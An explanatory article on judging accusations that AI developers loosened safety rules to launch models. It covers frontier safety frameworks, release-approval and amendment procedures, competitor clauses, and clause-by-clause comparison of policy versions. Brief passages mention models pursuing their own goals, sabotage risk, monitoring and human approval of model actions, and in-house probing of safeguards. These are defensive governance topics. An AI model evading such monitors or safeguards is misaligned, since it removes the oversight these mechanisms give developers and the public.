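# Were safety rules changed to let an AI model launch? How to judge the claim, and how release decisions are meant to prevent it

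## What the accusation says and what would have to be true

Companies that build the most capable AI models write their own safety rules. A safety rule here means any written requirement about how the company will test a model, what protections it will put around it, when it will hold it back, or how the model must behave. A company can usually rewrite its own rules, and people sometimes accuse a developer of doing so just before a release to avoid falling behind a rival.

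The following example is typical of the accusation. On 8 May 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, with the post *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Five days later it released a new flagship model, announced in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). Google's developer conference opened the next day, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4o* (2024) called the timing "undoubtedly not a coincidence". The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI loosened anything on 8 May, or whether GPT-4o would otherwise have had to wait, though listed in this order they suggest that OpenAI loosened its rules to get the model out in time.

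Public complaints about AI companies and safety are often much broader than this accusation. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a third-party review which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that Arizona argues the company let commercial priorities overshadow essential safety measures. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving its safeguards. Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims. A court could find that a company misled its customers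 about safety without finding that anyone changed a rule to allow a launch. So the lawsuits are weak evidence for the narrower claim, though they help explain why people find it easy to believe.

### Four propositions

The narrower claim says that a developer changed a safety rule to let a model launch. For that to be true, four things have to be true:

1. A safety rule changed.
2. The change weakened it.
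3. The change had to do with the launch: the people who made it had that launch in view.
4. The launch, or its date, depended on the change.

If the first is false, so are the others. If it is true, the others can still be true or false mostly independently of one another, and the accusation fails if any of them is false.

The first proposition is true only if there was a material change, meaning one that alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. That is harder to establish than it looks, because a company can publish a rule without changing it, or reword a rule without changing anyone's duties. OpenAI wrote that the Model Spec reflected documentation it already used, along with its research experience and work in progress. Some of the text may therefore have been in force inside the company for months before publication, and some may have been new.

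For the accusation to hold, the change must also have weakened the rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared two versions of the risk policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams attack its safeguards to look for weaknesses. In August 2025 it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. On paper that is clearly weaker, but Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document, or the other way round. If a long revision tightens one clause and loosens another, the accuser has to point to the clause that bears on the model in question.

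People most often confuse the third and fourth propositions. Suppose a rule requires six weeks of outside testing before a launch, and a month before a planned launch the developer cuts this to two weeks. If the testers had already finished their six weeks, the launch did not depend on the change, even if the launch was the managers' only reason for making it. If the testers had only just begun, the old rule would have delayed the launch by some weeks. The model might well have passed in the end, but if a rival was about to release something, avoiding that delay could be the whole reason for the change, which is why the fourth proposition mentions the date.

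A launch can also depend on a rule change that no one made for its sake. For example, a legal team that has spent a year redrafting a policy may remove an obstacle that nobody on the product side had noticed. A regulator who cares about the protection users actually had might find that case just as serious, but a board member who wants to know whether the managers acted in good faith would not.

### Three accusations that sound the same

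A related accusation is that the developer shortened its testing without changing the rule. A company can commit to testing a model before release without saying how long the testing will last. If testers then get one week where they used to get six, comparing versions of the rule won't reveal the cut, because the text is the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That pressure can lead a developer to shorten testing even if the rule stays the same. The evidence for or against this accusation is in test plans and logs.

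A second accusation is that the developer broke a rule, which differs from changing one. A company that changes a rule before acting complies with the new version, and is in breach only if it acts first. Journalists and critics can confuse the two accusations. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released the model without meeting requirements it had "previously promised". The promise was in a September 2023 policy. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version history linked to a redline (a copy marked to show every difference between two versions) that discussed the changes to that commitment. Once a company has revised a promise, readers need to ask when and why it did so, as well as whether it kept the original, and this requires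 different evidence.

Vague wording also makes it harder to tell whether a developer broke a rule or changed it. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Rules worded this way are hard to break, so a developer will seldom need to change them.

The third is that the developer never wrote the rule down. Stelling and colleagues scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, and all twelve scored zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. If one of those developers pressured an evaluator to soften a report in the week before a launch, it would not have changed or broken its published policy. People might reasonably object, but they would be objecting to a gap in the rules.

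### What counts as a safety rule

Outsiders need to know three kinds of document, and they connect with a launch in different ways.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on catastrophic risk. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of 43 versions of these documents from twelve developers, notes that their names vary and include Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). Bengio and colleagues describe the core of these frameworks as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice create and use a biological weapon, the developer will apply stronger security, tighter controls on use, and monitoring. The level of dangerous capability that triggers these measures is the threshold, and the measures are the safeguards. OpenAI said in its announcement of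 GPT-4o that it deploys only models that score "medium" or below once safeguards are in place. GPT-4o scored medium because of its rating for persuasion; its ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for autonomy were low.

A framework can forbid a release outright, so the fourth proposition has a fairly definite meaning for this kind of rule. But most frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. A journalist who wants to know whether a company relaxed its rules for how its chatbot talks to distressed users will probably have to look elsewhere.

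The behaviour specification is the place to look for a rule change, because it says how a model should respond to users. OpenAI's first Model Spec had broad objectives, firm rules, and default behaviours for everything else. In its worked examples, the model should refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting, but should help a shopkeeper who asks which methods thieves commonly use. OpenAI planned to use the document to guide the researchers and trainers who do reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. A specification of this sort mostly affects a model during training, well before launch day, so the relevant date is when trainers began to follow a given wording.

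A specification can still affect a launch decision. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. If a company scores models against its own specification, loosening a line in it could raise a model's score without any change to the model.

The third kind of rule covers internal testing and approval procedures, which set who runs which tests, for how long, and who gives final approval. Companies publish at most an outline of these procedures, so a change may not be visible to outsiders.

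A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, and it contains evidence about how the developer applied its rules. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes safety tests that the company ran before deployment in line with the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, developers edit system cards after publication, and a card may come out later than the model. The changelog in Anthropic's card lists a September 2025 correction to the figures for one of the tests. OpenAI called the GPT-4o system card "forthcoming" on the day it launched the model.

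### What counts as a release

"Before the launch" is imprecise because a release usually has stages. The developer's own staff use the model first, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything available to the public. Outside testers, selected customers or some fraction of users then get limited access. The public launch comes last, and it may also happen in stages.

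GPT-4o went through most of this in no more than a few months. Some weeks before the announcement, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots were trying a mysterious model labelled "gpt2-chatbot". VentureBeat reported that OpenAI researcher William Fedus had confirmed it was GPT-4o, and Willison (2024), in *Hello GPT-4o*, recalled seeing it there for "the past few weeks". On 13 May OpenAI began to release text and image features to the public. It promised paying subscribers a test version of the new voice mode in the following weeks, and promised audio and video features to "a small group of trusted partners".

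So a rule that OpenAI published on 8 May came before the launch event, before the voice mode, and apparently after members of the public had started using the model. Which of these events matters depends on the stage the rule governs. A framework may restrict internal use, or even further training, long before there is a product to announce. The release decision, meaning the internal approval to make a model available, can come well before the public date. A change made after that decision can't have been a condition of it unless the approval was provisional.

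### Why a rival's launch creates pressure

When a rival releases a better model, delay hurts a company immediately, because reviewers compare the two products that week and customers begin to move. The harm from a missed risk is uncertain and comes later, if at all. Suppose a delay costs the company $C$, the extra testing has a probability $p$ of catching a fault that would otherwise do harm $H$, and the company would bear a share $s$ of that harm. Then waiting benefits the company financially only if $s \times p \times H$ is greater than $C$. Managers can estimate $C$ from last week's sales, but nobody has a good estimate of $p$, and $H$ may lie years away. The share $s$ can be small, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company and is hard to trace to its source. Bengio and colleagues make the same point when they say that diffuse and delayed harms give private firms less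 reason to invest in safety. This tilts decision-makers towards the earlier date even if they aren't reckless.

That argument is about incentives in general and doesn't identify any decision that gave way to them. On the day of the GPT-4o launch, Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*, described OpenAI as working to keep its lead in an increasingly crowded market. That description would have fitted most leading developers in most months since, including months when they left their rules alone or made them stricter. PetaPixel's remark about Google's conference, if it is right, explains why OpenAI picked 13 May for the launch, but not why it published the Model Spec on 8 May.

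### When a change before a launch is legitimate

Developers often discover that a rule is badly written when they build a new model. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a living document that evolves as OpenAI collects feedback and finds new cases that need a rule, and new models are a good source of such cases. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's ability to speak brought novel risks, and said that at launch it would restrict the model to a selection of preset voices. That limit would make no sense for a model that only writes. Or suppose a rule forbids releasing any model that scores above 50 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge. A new model scores 60, and the testers find that it did so by repeating answers from a textbook that any library holds. The developer would be right to replace the test, and could hardly have known to do so earlier.

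Good and bad reasons for changing a rule tend to arise at the same time, when a finished model is waiting for release. Stelling and colleagues accept that some revisions reflect a discovery that the original commitment was poorly calibrated. But they object that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening when a developer gives no change log or reasons, and they think this ambiguity may matter most near high-stakes deployment decisions. They contrast such cases with the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally but came with extensive public reasoning. Dropping that commitment was still a weakening, but published reasons give outsiders something to check. One useful check is whether the reasons would hold up with no launch pending, as they would in the case of the textbook answers.

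## How developers decide on a release and who may change the rules

When a model fails a badly designed test, someone at the company has to decide that the test was at fault, and someone has to decide that the model can be released. If one person makes both decisions under a deadline, the time pressure can easily bias their judgement of the test. Committees, board powers and reporting channels can guard against this, but how well they work depends on details such as who picks the committee, whether its advice is binding, and whether the executive who approves a launch can also rewrite the rule.

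### From test scores to a launch at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a complete procedure, from the first tests to the final approval. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, so parts of the procedure may change.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves AI, and each area has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended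 critical systems without human help.

Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

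Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI sets a score for each one in advance, called the indicative threshold. A model that reaches this score may have a dangerous level of capability. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator.

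The group considers the scores, but they don't determine its finding. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Under a rule like this, the group could discount the score of 60 that the model got by repeating a textbook, without having to change the rule's wording. That flexibility is sensible because tests are often poor, but it also means that a company can get a model past a threshold by judgement alone.

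If the model has reached High, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm after release, choose safeguards for each, and decide how well each safeguard has to work. To guard against criminals, they might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, and limit access to trusted customers. They also have to consider that the model could act harmfully on its own, which calls for measures such as restricted permissions and human approval of its actions. They then send the Safety Advisory Group a Safeguards Report with an estimate of the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which is reasonable management but gives the schedule some weight in the decision.

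The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying. The system card is the usual place to look for them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research in a sealed-off environment, use by OpenAI employees, and release to people outside the company. A model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. Anyone judging an accusation therefore has to find the dates of at least two approvals, one for internal use and one for release. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many of them the group sees.

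### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release, and OpenAI says explicitly that it has no power to "filibuster". Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives, but they also mean that a member who opposes a launch the leadership wants depends on that leadership for reappointment.

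OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the group, the group's decisions and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore leaves evidence of it, which ought to discourage doing so.

The board has more power than the group. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But a launch doesn't have to wait for the committee's approval, and OpenAI sets no minimum time between the chief executive's decision and the release. Directors who learn of a problem a week after the launch can still order the model withdrawn, but by then people will have used it and withdrawing it will be harder.

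All of these people depend on the staff who prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outside organisations now do some of the checking too. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their protocols cover disputes and publication, which should make it harder to misreport a test, but evaluating a model is a different job from approving its release.

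### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, decided together whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Neither body had a vote on the decision, but they were notified before the launch, so a director who objected had at least a chance to act.

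Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 24 February 2026, introduced the Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the company commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that the company thinks pose significant additional risks. It gives an overall assessment of risk and the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment.

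The Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees compliance. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have required the board to sign off on any model above a certain capability level, and they think the burden would have been relatively small.

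Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the Trust new powers to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, version history). Version 3.0 had guaranteed outside review only when a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. The trustees can now get a second opinion if they suspect that the company has rationalised a launch, although requesting a review doesn't in itself stop the launch.

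Employees are another check. Staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and anyone on the staff can report a suspected violation anonymously. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation, adding channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. A third party also reviews each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. These measures would make it hard for a few managers to ignore a rule in secret. Changing the rule would be easier, because an employee who suspected it was changed to allow a launch would be complaining about something the policy now permits.

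### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks of February 2025, the people who could stop a launch worked for the company that wanted it. At Google DeepMind, internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, were to approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold. Meta left the judgement to senior decision-makers, with advice from researchers inside and outside the company.

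xAI is harder to judge. It has published five versions of its policy, and *Silent Revision* found no account of any kind for the four revisions between them. An outsider can't learn from xAI what it meant to change, let alone who approved it.

### Who may amend the rule

OpenAI uses the same process to decide on launches and on changes to its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The person who approves a launch can therefore also change a rule that would block it.

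OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but not to announcing changes in advance, waiting before they take effect, or asking outsiders to review them. No provision keeps a model under the rules that applied when its tests began. If the framework blocked a model's release on Monday, the chief executive could adopt a new version of the framework on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday without breaking the amendment procedure.

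OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a more formal route for changes and exists to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Several officers can propose changes, including the general counsel, the head of preparedness and the executive leadership, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", though OpenAI doesn't promise the directors a vote. OpenAI then has to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public might read about a change up to a month after a launch that relied on it.

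Someone investigating a change should check which of the two documents contains the rule. Both describe the most dangerous level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires development to halt at that level. An executive who wanted to weaken that requirement could use the process in which the chief executive makes the final decision.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model called Astra as the first to reach Critical, two weeks after the company said it was rewriting the framework. The rewrite could just as well tighten the rules as loosen them. OpenAI also needs to write safeguards for Critical models, since it hasn't yet specified any, but the people writing the new rules know which model they will affect.

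At least under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a change, but the board had to approve it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. The company also logs changes on its website, with redlines for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the last of them dated 26 May 2026. Employees can see a new rule before the public does. They received the revised noncompliance policy in February 2026, and Anthropic published it on 24 March.

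One of Anthropic's amendments shows why a separate approver is useful. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past its policy's three-month deadline. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. The explanation is plausible, and outsiders know about the lapse only because Anthropic reported it. Still, a three-day overrun is a fairly weak reason to double the interval. An approver with no stake in the testing schedule could more easily ask whether four months would have been enough.

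Anthropic keeps the old wording of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects introduced with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One entry concerns an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, which was meant to match everything that participants in its bug bounty programme could find. The archive gives the text from 19 February 2026, the target date of 1 January 2027, the completion date of 6 October 2026, and the date of removal from the Roadmap, 19 October, so a reader can compare the result with the original promise. Binding rules would benefit more from the same treatment, since Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

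A waiting period before amendments take effect would do most to discourage last-minute changes. Changing the rule then speeds up a release only if the wait is shorter than the time the model still needs to satisfy the old rule. If the testers need three more weeks and amendments take 30 days to come into force, amending the rule would not get the model out sooner. Advance notice gives employees, directors and regulators time to object while the model is still inside the company. Outside reviewers might notice when the reasons for a change convince only people who have spent a year building the model.

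Developers could also fix the rules for each model at the start of its assessment. But a company would then have to keep using a bad test until the next model, as in the textbook case, and it could not tighten its rules at once if it discovered a new danger. Developers could solve both problems by allowing changes that tighten a rule and letting someone other than the launch's sponsor approve any others. OpenAI already has a fast-track review for cases where a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

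### When a rival's release lowers the requirement

A competitor clause lets a developer lower a requirement without amending the text of its rules. The clearest example is section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects fewer people.

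OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

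Under these limits, OpenAI couldn't invoke the clause over a rumour about a rival's plans, or over a rival's model that was popular but not dangerous. Nor could it use the clause to justify cutting a week of tests because Google had a conference the next day. Journalists could also look for the public acknowledgement, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether it has to come before the launch.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI applies it to itself and to one decision at a time. Suppose five developers have the same clause, and a sixth releases an unprotected model. Each of the five finds that relaxing its own safeguards would add 2 per cent to the overall risk, and decides that this isn't meaningful. If all five relax their safeguards, they add about 10 per cent together, although each has met the condition. The requirement to stay more protective than the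 rival prevents them from matching the sixth developer's lack of safeguards, but all five could end up only slightly more protective.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards around them. OpenAI attaches none of the section 4.3 conditions to that step. The group could therefore conclude that modest safeguards are enough because similar models are already available, and no one would have to announce an adjustment. A lower estimate of the risk can help a launch as much as a lower requirement, and it's harder to spot from outside. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also refers to marginal risk relative to competitors.

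Anthropic's policy had a narrow competitor clause from the start. Williams and Freund recount that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic could therefore have acted on a forecast, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's model exists.

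Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic removed its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, which had implied that it would pause alone if it had to. It also divided its measures into those it will take whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, and security measures. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will go beyond its own baseline only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead over them.

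Anthropic's old policy set strict requirements that the company could lower by invoking an exception, whereas it now starts with lower requirements and needs a reason to raise them. Someone checking whether Anthropic invoked an exception to launch a model may find nothing, because the stricter measure applies only if the company has a clear lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and in a close race it can always find a benchmark on which another company is ahead.

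Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. This is a weak commitment, since any company can do the same. Version 3.0 did add a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if Anthropic has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at comparable cost.

### Is it pointless to pause alone?

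Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that if it paused while others continued, the dangerous capabilities would arrive anyway and less careful developers would lead. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument depends on rivals not slowing down in response, and on Anthropic being more careful than they are. A critic can accept the first point and still be uneasy about the second, because every developer can claim to be more careful than its rivals.

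Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause. Events just before the change fit this argument. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to explain, in an "affirmative case", how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

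A supporter can take this as proof that the old rule made it harder for the company to be honest, and add that Anthropic had already chosen to write reports on sabotage risk for its new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. The dates also fit a critic's account, that Anthropic removed a hurdle shortly before one of its models reached it.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They see three options Anthropic had if it couldn't protect a model adequately. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could openly drop the commitment and publish more about its risks, as it did. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought Anthropic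 was likely to pause. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any of the protections already in place.

They also take the drawbacks seriously. Under the old commitment, releasing a model without adequate protections would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal that could have moved governments to act. A Risk Report that concludes the danger is too high and then justifies deployment won't have the same effect. Anthropic's new promises are also harder to believe because many people had understood the old commitment as binding and the company hadn't corrected them. Most of the new transparency relies on Anthropic's own reporting, so the company is still, as they put it, "grading its own homework".

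Their argument that openness is better than a promise no one will keep is a good argument about honesty but a weaker one about safety. A commitment that a company would probably break still has some value if breaking it would be embarrassing enough to make managers hesitate.

The broader objection is that one developer's exception triggers the next one's. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, each would take stricter measures only if the others did or if it had a clear lead. Developers that were all strict would have a reason to stay strict, but if all were lax and the race was close, each would have a reason to stay lax and no one's policy would require a first move. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency in return.

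They also point out that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation, since regulation would bind its rivals too. Anthropic's chief executive did set out principles for legislation in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

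The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index supported the critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

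The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so a more sceptical panel might have graded differently. Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt and protect as they see fit. The grades rest largely on public documents and reporting, plus a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer. These sources reasonably support the finding that four companies promise less than they used to, but they show much less about how any of them decided on a particular launch.

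It also does not establish that one company's retreat caused another's. All four face the same market, and each might have weakened its commitments without looking at the others. There is some evidence that developers borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. This borrowing made the framework more detailed. To show that exceptions spread in the same way, a critic would need evidence that a developer cited a rival's weaker rule, in public or in papers to its board, when it loosened its own.

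## Establishing what changed in the rule

Anyone who says that a developer loosened a rule needs both the old text and the new one, and has to compare them clause by clause. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute did this on a large scale in *Silent Revision*, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. The same method works for a single accusation. By Zhu's count OpenAI's first framework contained 41 commitments, few enough for one person to check by hand. The steps are:

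1. Get both versions, from the developer or from a web archive.
2. Record the date and the hash of each file.
3. List every commitment in the old text.
4. Find the passage in the new text that governs the same matter, then look for commitments that are entirely new.
5. Mark each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added.
6. Compare the result with the developer's own account of the revision.

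### Getting the right files

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Comparing hashes can therefore reveal when a developer has replaced a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial. OpenAI, for example, corrected punctuation and removed a duplicated passage. Meta made more serious changes to version 1.1 of its framework. In a copy from 28 March 2025, the words "match or" were missing from the statement of which models the framework covers, so a model that only equalled the most capable ones was no longer in scope. Meta had also changed the trigger for a decision not to release from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Both files are labelled 1.1, so two people comparing "version 1.1" with version 2 could get different answers. A new hash shows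 that the files differ but not how, so someone still has to read them.

The developer's site is the best source for the current text, and often for older ones. For versions missing there, the Internet Archive's dated copies show that a file was online by a certain day, though the developer may have posted it earlier. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an entry for a superseded text, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), though the entry refers readers to the official source for the authoritative wording. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu used such trackers to find versions, but never as the only evidence that one existed. Zhu has also published the collected frameworks with their hashes, which saves much of the work for revisions up to the summer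 of 2026.

Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can see the company's description of the changes but can't check it against those versions.

The developer's explanation is worth saving along with the rule, because companies edit those too. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk noted that version 3.1, of April 2026, was the company's only version to come without a press release. Google DeepMind instead described it in two paragraphs added to its September 2025 post about version 3.0, so a copy of that post saved in 2025 would lack them.

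### Listing and matching the commitments

Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the developer is its subject and it either promises something, however weakly, or describes a standing practice ("we test every model before release"). Zhu includes conditional promises but excludes definitions, descriptions of risks, reports of past tests and statements about other people's duties.

An investigator who skips the full list and goes straight to the clause that seems to have changed will tend to find what they were looking for, and may miss a counterpart elsewhere in the document. The counterpart is the passage that covers the same subject, even if the developer has renumbered it, moved it to another section or reworded it completely.

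Sometimes the counterpart is in another document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised plans for security audits, with details such as a sample-based audit of whether controls worked and tests by renowned outside experts. Those promises aren't in version 3.0, but the Frontier Compliance Framework says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed, so Zhu marked the commitment as relocated. It would be wrong to report that Anthropic had abandoned security audits. However, the new wording is much less specific, and Anthropic's account of version 3.0 doesn't point readers to it.

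OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* thirteen months after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so a promise in the later document can't show that OpenAI had merely moved a commitment in April 2025.

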